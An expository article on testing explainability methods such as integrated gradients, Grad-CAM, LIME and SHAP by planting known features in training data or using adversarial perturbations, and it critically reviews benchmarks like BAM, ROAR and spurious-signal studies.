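# Dataset Modifications and Adversarial Perturbations as Ground Truth for Testing Explainability Methods

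## Why explainers need a known right answer, and two ways to make one

Explainability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Many of them, called explainers, score each feature of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a review, by how much it contributed to the prediction. A feature's score is its attribution, and the scores laid out over an image form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. People use these maps to check that a model relies on sensible evidence, for instance that a medical classifier responds to diseased tissue and not to a stamp in the corner of the scan.

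Checking an explainer is hard because ordinary models come without ground truth, which here means knowing which features a prediction depends on without relying on any explainer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers can create ground truth by altering the data a model learns from, or by leaving the model unchanged and altering its input.

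### How the common explainers work

Seven explainers recur in the experiments. Five use gradients, the derivatives of the model's output, so they need access to the inside of the network. The other two, LIME and SHAP, only need to run the model on altered inputs.

Gradient saliency is the simplest of these methods. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and use its magnitude as that pixel's attribution. Near any given image, the network is roughly linear, and these derivatives are the weights of that linear function. One backward pass computes them for every pixel.

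Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes that backward pass at the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The method sets the gradient to zero wherever a unit was inactive in the forward pass or the gradient arriving from above is negative. The resulting images are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient.

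A plain gradient can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ nothing, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

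$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the example, with baseline 0, $x$ gets its full credit of 1.

The gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To smooth out these changes, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting gradient maps. The averaged map changed little beyond 50 copies.

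Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map is a coarse grid that records where in the image the network detected a learned pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, sums the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part. For the networks used in the paper, the result is a map of only 14 by 14 cells.

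LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box. It cuts an image into segments (groups of neighbouring pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out segments.

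SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice a variant called Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, using a particular choice of weights.

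These definitions can give different answers even for a function that everybody understands. Suppose we want to explain $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with both inputs at 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all the way along the line. Shapley averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. A test therefore needs a weaker requirement than one exact set of numbers. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that an explanation is bad under any definition of attribution if it highlights features that the model completely ignores.

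### Convincing people is a different test

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that the literature often conflates. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects or finds convincing.

The words a classifier relies on can differ greatly from those a person would consider evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but it occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". An annotator asked to underline the evidence for atheism would not underline "Posting".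 Scored against that annotator, an explainer that correctly exposed the classifier's reliance on "Posting" would fail, while one that underlined "God" would pass whether or not the classifier used that word.

Image tests have the same problem. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for Grad-CAM, an explainer scores a hit if the point with the highest attribution falls inside the object that a human annotator marked. Other tests measure how much attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box. Sundararajan and colleagues object that pixels outside the box may also contribute to the prediction. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. A box test penalises this map equally whether the network used the leaf, which would make the map correct, or ignored it, which would make the map wrong.

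Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random images and asked, among other things, whether the highlights stayed on the object. They said they did this because no ground truth existed. SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read than raw gradients, but they may not be more accurate, since nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth, as Zhou and colleagues remark. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some existing methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compared these methods to edge detectors. Maps like these can look convincing because an object's outline looks like a good explanation of almost any classifier.

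Explanations can help people do a task even when they misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that look more plausible and would make better decisions, although every highlight is false. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge reads one for a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

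Language models have widened the gap because they can produce fluent, persuasive accounts of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model.

### Removing features and watching what happens

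One family of proxies leaves human opinion out. If a map is right, destroying the pixels it scores highest should damage the prediction more than destroying others. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes such a procedure. The tester overwrites regions of the image one after another, most relevant first, and records the class score at every step, then repeats the exercise with the least relevant first. A good map makes the score collapse early in one order and hold up for a long time in the other, and the area between the two curves is the mark. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write the most-relevant-first half, known as Deletion, as

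$$\mathrm{Del}(x, m, e, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x^e_k)_c$$

where $m(\cdot)_c$ is the model's output for class $c$ and $x^e_k$ is the input without the $k$ features that the map $e$ ranks highest. Lower is better.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this goes wrong even on a function as simple as OR. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is on, and both are on. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on, so whichever is removed first looks useless. The scores below include a third feature, $x_3$, which the model ignores.

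| Order of removal | Output after 1 | Output after 2 | Output after 3 | Deletion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

After one removal, the test can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one it ignores. The average over the full sequence of removals favours the correct rankings, so the failure is worst when a test stops early, as tests on images usually do. Gevaert and colleagues, for good reason, mask at most 15% of the pixels.

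A tester can't remove a pixel from a picture, only overwrite it with black, noise or an average colour, and the result resembles nothing in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that was right on 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. So missing information explains about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points, and the rest comes from testing the network on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

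RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch, and compares their accuracy with that of networks retrained after random removal. This takes a lot of computation, and the study needed 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each. Retraining does solve the problem it was designed for, as a test on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, showed. The test used the worst possible ranking, which placed all the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

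But retraining produces a different network. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict the label equally well and the original model uses only $x_1$. A faithful explainer gives $x_1$ all the credit. If $x_1$ is overwritten throughout the dataset, the retrained model learns $x_2$ and is as accurate as before, so the explainer scores poorly even though it was right, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Hooker and colleagues knew about redundant features and suggested measuring accuracy at many levels of removal, since it should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. That would show that the data held copies, but not which one the original model was using. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it measures where the information lies in the data, and they wanted to know what a given model does with it.

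The shape of the overwritten area can also leak information, because a bird-shaped hole still shows that the image contained a bird. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, report that leakage is not limited to outlines. In their experiments on small datasets built from AND and OR rules, every explainer they analysed produced scores that encoded some information about the class, which a retrained network could pick up from the mask.

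*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution map can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. The counterexample has two pixels, each an independent coin flip, and a label equal to pixel 1. Some models rely on pixel 1 and others on pixel 2, and an accurate map ranks the pixel the model relies on highest. For a model that relies on pixel 2, removing the top-ranked pixel leaves pixel 1 in place, so a retrained network can still predict the label. A map that ranks pixel 1 highest for every model contains no information about any of them, but it gets a better score because removing its top-ranked pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

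Song and colleagues found a similar effect with real pictures when they blurred attribution maps with a standard filter. The filter has no access to the model or the image, so blurring cannot add information about the model. But the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. The likely cause is the shape of the removed regions. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random positions, but only 28% accurate when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

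### Two ways to make the answer known

Zhou and colleagues motivate a different approach with an imaginary hospital project. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre watermarks its images with a small timestamp in the top-left corner. Because the centre sees many more cancer cases, the watermark predicts the label, and the network may learn to rely on it.

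Someone who suspected the watermark could run the network on the same images with and without it. But nobody can list every such artefact beforehand, so people turn to explainers. We cannot tell from the hospital's own data whether an explainer would have caught this one, because the network might be using either the watermark or the tissue, as a doctor would. An attribution map that ignores the corner is wrong if the network uses the watermark and right if it uses the tissue.

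Dataset modification removes the doubt about which features a model uses by changing the data and training a model on them. The experimenter starts with unwatermarked X-rays and reassigns their labels at random, so that the tissue no longer predicts them well. The experimenter then stamps a watermark on the images of one class. With the original labels, the network could still rely on the tissue instead of the watermark. If the network trained on the modified data predicts the labels better than the tissue allows, it must be using the watermark, and a faithful explainer has to identify the watermark as important. The experimenter knows this from how the data were made, before running any explainer.

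The other method changes an input image instead of retraining the network. The experimenter takes an X-ray that the network classifies as healthy and searches for a change to its pixels that switches the output to cancer. Because the two images differ only in those pixels, changing them caused the switch, and an explainer applied to the altered image should point to them. If the experimenter allows changes only in the top-left corner, which makes this a localised attack, the known cause is in the same place as the watermark was.

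A change of this sort is an adversarial perturbation: a small change to an input, found by optimisation against a fixed model, that changes the prediction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gives a formal statement. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image whose $m$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and $l$ the class the experimenter wants to see. The task is to find the perturbation $r$ that solves

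$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One constraint requires the model to output $l$ for $x + r$, and the other keeps $x + r$ a valid image. In the hospital example, $x$ is the X-ray that the network classified as healthy and $l$ is "cancer". If the model already outputs $l$ for $x$, the solution is $r = 0$.

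Solving this exactly is hard in general, so the paper minimises a substitute over the same range of valid images:

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r, l)$$

The loss measures how far the model is from answering $l$, and the constant $c > 0$ sets how heavily a large perturbation is penalized. A search over $c$ looks for a value at which the model classifies the perturbed input as $l$. If the loss were convex, the method would find the exact minimum. Neural networks are not convex, so it finds a small perturbation that is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

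Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, summarize adversarial examples as $x \to x' \Rightarrow f(x) \neq f(x')$. They note that these are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which also alter an input to change the output, but to interpret the model rather than deceive it. Most of their survey covers attacks that distort the attribution map without changing the prediction. Perturbations that serve as ground truth do change the prediction, and they are found without using the explainer under test.

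## Pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

The earliest dataset modifications left the labels unchanged. Researchers added something associated with the class to each picture, such as a caption or a background, and trained a network on the result. Using the addition helps the network predict the class, but it isn't necessary because the rest of the picture still predicts the class too.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. They varied the noise in these captions, meaning how often a random word replaced the correct one. Then they tested each network on photographs without captions. The more a network had relied on the caption, the more its accuracy should fall. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than the caption at every noise level,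 even when all the training captions were correct. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier.

One of these networks had access to a caption that perfectly predicted the label, but it mostly used something else to classify cabs. Anyone who treated the caption as the ground truth because it matched the label would have marked correct attribution maps as wrong.

Kim and colleagues also showed 50 online workers attribution maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers picked the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result could mean either that the maps were bad or that the workers misread good ones.

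TCAV, the method the paper proposes, produces a score for a concept rather than a map. The user collects example images of a concept, such as captions, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal activations on those images from its activations on others. The classifier gives a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the class score. TCAV only covers concepts the user thought to test, which matters in some later experiments.

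### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark for scoring explainers without human judges. It consists of photographs of scenes with an object pasted in at a random position, covering between a third and a half of the scene. There are 10 kinds of object (such as backpack, bird and dog) and 10 kinds of scene (such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field), with 1,000 images for each pairing, or 100,000 in total. Yang and Kim filtered out scenes that already contained one of the objects.

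Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two networks. The object network learned to identify the object, and the scene network learned to identify the scene. Yang and Kim then separated the objects from the scenes and tested both networks on each part. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
| --- | --- | --- |
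| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The top row is the most informative. Each object appears equally often in each scene, so the scene carries no information about which object is in it. A network that identifies the object correctly 91.1% of the time must therefore be using the object. By the same reasoning, the scene network must be using the scene. The two results near 10% add little, because no network could do better than guessing when the picture no longer contains what it has to identify.

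The objects still affect the scene network, perhaps only because they hide part of the scene. Its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when the objects were removed, and it became more confident about most of the images it classified correctly. Nobody knows how much attribution the objects should receive, so Yang and Kim make only relative claims. They say that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and that it matters less to the scene network than the patch of scene it covers.

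They also built a graded version by training ten scene networks on pictures in which every bamboo forest contained a dog. For the first network, no other scene class had dogs. For each network after that, one more class had them, until dogs appeared in all ten classes and no longer helped identify the scene. To check how much each network depended on the dog, they measured its accuracy on bamboo forests with and without one. Removing the dog cut accuracy from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had dogs in training, and from 95% to 93% when every class had them.

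The drop was between 14 and 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and never more than 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. This looks more like a step than the general decline Yang and Kim describe as dogs become more common. The series therefore gives better support for separating networks for which the dog is useful in classification from those for which it is not than for ranking all ten.

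### Two scores for an explainer

Yang and Kim rescale each attribution map so that its values lie between 0 and 1. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a region $c$ (the pixels of the pasted object), they take the average attribution inside the region:

$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} e_i(f,x)$$

where $e_i(f,x)$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $|c|$ is the number of pixels in the region. Averaging $g_c$ over the images that the network classifies correctly gives $G_c(f)$. The model contrast score is the difference between two networks:

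$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_{\text{object}}) - G_c(f_{\text{scene}})$$

A good explainer should give a large positive difference. An explainer that always returned a blank map would pass a test that only checked whether the scene network's maps give the object a low score. Explainers also work on different scales, so their raw values aren't comparable.

The input dependence rate needs only the scene network. It compares the attribution of the object with the attribution of the same patch of the picture when the object is not there:

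$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,g_c(f_{\text{scene}}, x_n^{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_{\text{scene}}, x_n^{\text{without}})\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Yang and Kim treat $1 - \mathrm{IDR}$ as a false positive rate, the share of images in which the explainer gives more weight to a less important feature.

Suppose an explainer produces these average attributions for the dog's region in four images:

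| Image | Object network, dog present | Scene network, dog present | Scene network, dog absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The object network's average is 0.60 and the scene network's is 0.30, so the model contrast score is the difference, 0.30. In images 1, 2 and 4, the dog gets less attribution than the scene it covers, so the input dependence rate is 3/4. A blank map would score 0 on both metrics.

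TCAV had the highest contrast score, with Grad-CAM just behind. SmoothGrad came next and improved on the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation hardly reacted to the change of network, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps whether or not the dog was useful. In the graded series, too, only TCAV and Grad-CAM followed the drop in accuracy closely. On the input dependence rate, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, against a baseline of about 50% for randomly chosen regions. (TCAV has no score here because it doesn't explain single images.)

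The plain gradient therefore ranks near the top on one score and low on the other. Yang and Kim conclude that people should choose an explainer by the score that matters for their application, and BAM includes another metric, based on an optimised input, for people who care about robustness. The rankings may also differ because the input dependence rate only records which of two numbers is smaller, so an explainer can do well on it with tiny differences that would barely affect the contrast score.

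Grad-CAM's good results also call for some caution. Its maps are coarse, and an object that spans a third of the picture is easy for a coarse map to locate. Yang and Kim report that the contrast scores were robust to the size and position of the objects. A more recent dataset, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), includes very small objects to challenge blob-like maps. It places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the network has to find the shape itself, as BAM's object network does.

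### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests which explainers can reveal which kinds of fault in a model, including reliance on a misleading background. To plant this fault, Adebayo and colleagues cut birds and dogs out of photographs, put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, the network still gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time, which they took as confirmation that it had learned the background.

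They compared the maps of 15 explainers with two ground-truth masks using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. One mask puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Against this mask, integrated gradients scored 0.70, SmoothGrad 0.63, the plain gradient 0.62, LIME 0.59, and Kernel SHAP and guided backpropagation 0.58. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored much lower, with 0.06 for the one that squares its values and 0.08 for the one that uses their variance.

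For the other mask, Adebayo and colleagues ran the explainer on the background without the animal and used the result to weight the ideal mask. Scores then ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the variance method scored highest, up from 0.08. This mask is weak ground truth because it comes partly from the explainer being tested. An explainer can score well by producing the same pattern on a background with or without the animal, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the network.

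The scores also lack a useful point of comparison. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with random noise, which scored about 0.000003, but almost any map with some structure would score higher than that. A better comparison would be the map from a network that does not rely on the background, which they measured in a similar setting two years later.

In the user study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They looked at dog pictures with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. The faulty model was trained on pictures in which each of ten breeds had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so participants could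 have learned little about the fault from the predictions alone.

With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty model and 4 for a normal one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model did not highlight what they expected, but they did not reject it as firmly as they rejected models with other faults, whose predictions were visibly wrong. The integrated gradients maps did not help participants tell the two models apart, with an average rating of 3.05 for the faulty model and 2.81 for the normal one.

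### Available features and used features

Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the bird-and-dog data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together, though they do not give the exact accuracies. If the network can recognise a dog without the bamboo, it has learned about dogs too, so a mask that gives the animal no attribution is not the ground truth.

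A toy classifier shows how little can be concluded from the 97% result. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the animal is a dog and $-1$ if it is a bird, and let $b$ be $+1$ for bamboo and $-1$ for sky. In the modified data, $a$ and $b$ are always equal. Suppose the classifier outputs "dog" whenever $w_a a + w_b b > 0$, and set $a$ to 0 if the animal is missing and $b$ to 0 if the background is missing. Integrated gradients and Shapley averaging divide the credit in the same way for a function this simple, and the last column shows the result.

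| $w_a$ (animal) | $w_b$ | Full pictures | Background alone | Animal alone | Background's share of the credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | correct | correct | guessing | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | correct | correct | correct | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | correct | correct | correct | 25% |

All three classifiers are perfectly accurate on full pictures and on backgrounds alone. Adebayo and colleagues assumed that theirs was the one in the top row. They could have checked by measuring its accuracy on animals alone. Zhou and colleagues ran that test, and their result fits the classifiers in the lower rows.

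*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It separates ground truth about how the data were generated, meaning which features are responsible for the label, from ground truth about the model, meaning which features influence its prediction, even if they are the wrong ones. Planting a correlation establishes only the first kind, so a further argument is needed to show that the model uses the planted feature.

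Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to BAM. A scene network can always rely on the scene, which predicts the label perfectly, no matter how strongly a pasted object also predicts it. This applies to the graded series with the dogs. Even the network trained on images where dogs appeared only in bamboo forests recognised 78% of bamboo forests without a dog. The 19-point drop suggests that it used the dog for some images. But Zhou and colleagues point out that BAM's checks use pictures unlike the training data, as do removal tests without retraining. This network's training data contained no bamboo forests without a dog.

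They also found two smaller gaps in these designs. The first, which also affects removal tests, is that an object's outline can leak information. A map that covers the bamboo and leaves out the dog may come from a network that uses the dog's contour. The second is that a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence. If only bamboo forests have dogs, the lack of a dog is a good reason to answer "bedroom", and a correct map of the bedroom might highlight a place where a dog could have been. A test that compares the map with a mask of the pasted object would count that highlight as an error.

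Zhou and colleagues fix the main weakness by randomly relabelling the images, so that the original content no longer reliably predicts the label. Only some of the earlier conclusions hold without that step.

BAM's comparison between the object network and the scene network is convincing. Because the dataset is balanced, the object network has to use the object, while the object doesn't help the scene network classify scenes. The object's attribution should therefore differ between the two networks, whatever the correct amounts are. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for both, so it must misrepresent at least one of them. The comparison also cancels out some of an explainer's biases, such as a bias toward sharp edges, because they raise the object's score under both networks.

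The input dependence rate is less well justified. It assumes that the object matters less than the scene behind it in every image, but the evidence for this is an average over many images. In images where the network's confidence hardly changed, it isn't clear that the object should receive less attribution.

The bird-and-dog scores support only a modest conclusion. The network used the background to some extent, since it could classify by background alone, and most of the explainers put some attribution there. The scores can't rank the explainers, because one that gave half the attribution to the dog might have been right. The objection also applies to the user study if the network there behaved similarly. A classifier that recognises both the beagle and the canyon is less defective than one that recognises only the canyon, so some of the participants' hesitation may have been reasonable.

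### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing check on what the network does. They used hand X-rays to classify bone age, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

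After training, they took images that did not contain the signal and that the network did not assign to the planted class $j$. They added the signal and counted how many images switched to $j$. They call this the spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \Pr\left[\,f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\,\right]$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counts as relying on the signal, and one with a score below 0.1 for every signal and every class counts as normal. The score tests whether the network uses the signal, not just whether the signal is available, because a high score requires the signal to outweigh the rest of the picture. In the toy classifier, this would require $w_b$ to be larger than $w_a$, but $w_a$ could still be nonzero. The study's ground truth gives all the attribution to the signal, so it overstates the signal's contribution when the hand or the dog also contributes.

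To measure false alarms, Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on an image and ran an explainer on two networks, one that relies on the tag and a normal one. They then compared each map with the ground truth for the first network. The table gives the SSIM scores. An explainer that works should score high in the columns marked "relies" and low in those marked "normal".

| Explainer | Hands, relies | Hands, normal | Knees, relies | Knees, normal | Dogs, relies | Dogs, normal |
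| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The similarity scores in the "relies" columns are fairly high, especially for guided backpropagation, but most of that similarity is also there when the network doesn't use the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relied on it. The gap between the two networks is widest on the hand X-rays, at 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation. Part of the similarity may come from empty space, since the ground truth for a small tag is blank almost everywhere and so are many attribution maps. We can learn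 little from a similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 to the planted region without a second network to compare it with, and this applies to the bird-and-dog scores as well.

The explainers did worse with the blurred background, scoring only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays for networks that relied on the blur. This result is uncertain because the paper's appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measurement, without explaining the difference.

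### When nobody suspects the signal

So far, the person running the explainer has known where to look. Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in an engineer who receives a finished network, does not know that it relies on a hospital tag, and looks at attribution maps for ordinary X-rays without the tag. An attribution map can only assign credit to things in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images. Grad-CAM could not expose the patch on a misclassified test image, because that image had no patch.

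There could still be indirect signs, such as a map that looks odd next to a normal network's map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing the two networks' maps on the same untagged images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the explainers and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The lower numbers don't quite support this, since they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did change. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and could not identify a tag from an unspecified change in the map.

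Their second user study tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only some knew that the model might rely on a planted signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions.

Among people who were not warned, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations may have made people a little more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Among people warned that there might be something to find, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. The median for SmoothGrad stayed at 3. TCAV had an advantage because somebody had already chosen the planted signal as one of the concepts to test.

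Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the claim that the maps contain no trace of an unknown signal. They criticise the similarity measures because the values have no clear zero point. In a test with artificial explainers, a perfect set of heatmaps scored 1.000 against the ground truth, but pure noise still scored 0.965. They instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on a planted signal. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50%, the explanations probably contain no usable information about the signal.

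The pictures were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right between 72% and 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for images that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the affected class, even though a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

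Cardozo and colleagues therefore show that relying on a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, including where nobody would look. This doesn't help the engineer much yet, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose answer was known, all trained on the same data with the same signal. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed to it in the picture. An explainer could also do well on this test with maps that are wrong about which pixels matter, as long as the errors differ between kinds of network.

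## Random labels and a planted mark

In the experiments with pasted objects, swapped backgrounds and hospital tags, the rest of the image still predicted the label, so a network could do well without using the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by randomizing the labels before planting a feature.

### Reassigning the labels

Take a dataset with two classes. For each image, the experimenter keeps the label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, without looking at the image. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and a network recognises the original class perfectly. It will be right on 80% of the images, because the other 20% now carry the wrong label and nothing in the picture shows which ones they are. If $r = 0.2$, the network does best by always answering the opposite class, which again makes it right 80% of the time. The expected accuracy of any model that relies only on the original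 picture therefore has a ceiling:

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

At $r = 0.5$ the ceiling is 50%, and the picture doesn't help predict the label. For more than two classes, the experimenter makes a table of the probabilities that each old class turns into each new one, and the ceiling is the largest entry in the table.

The accuracy has to be measured on test images, because a large network can memorise the random labels of its training images. Memorising them does not help it predict the test labels, which come from separate coin tosses.

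### Planting the mark

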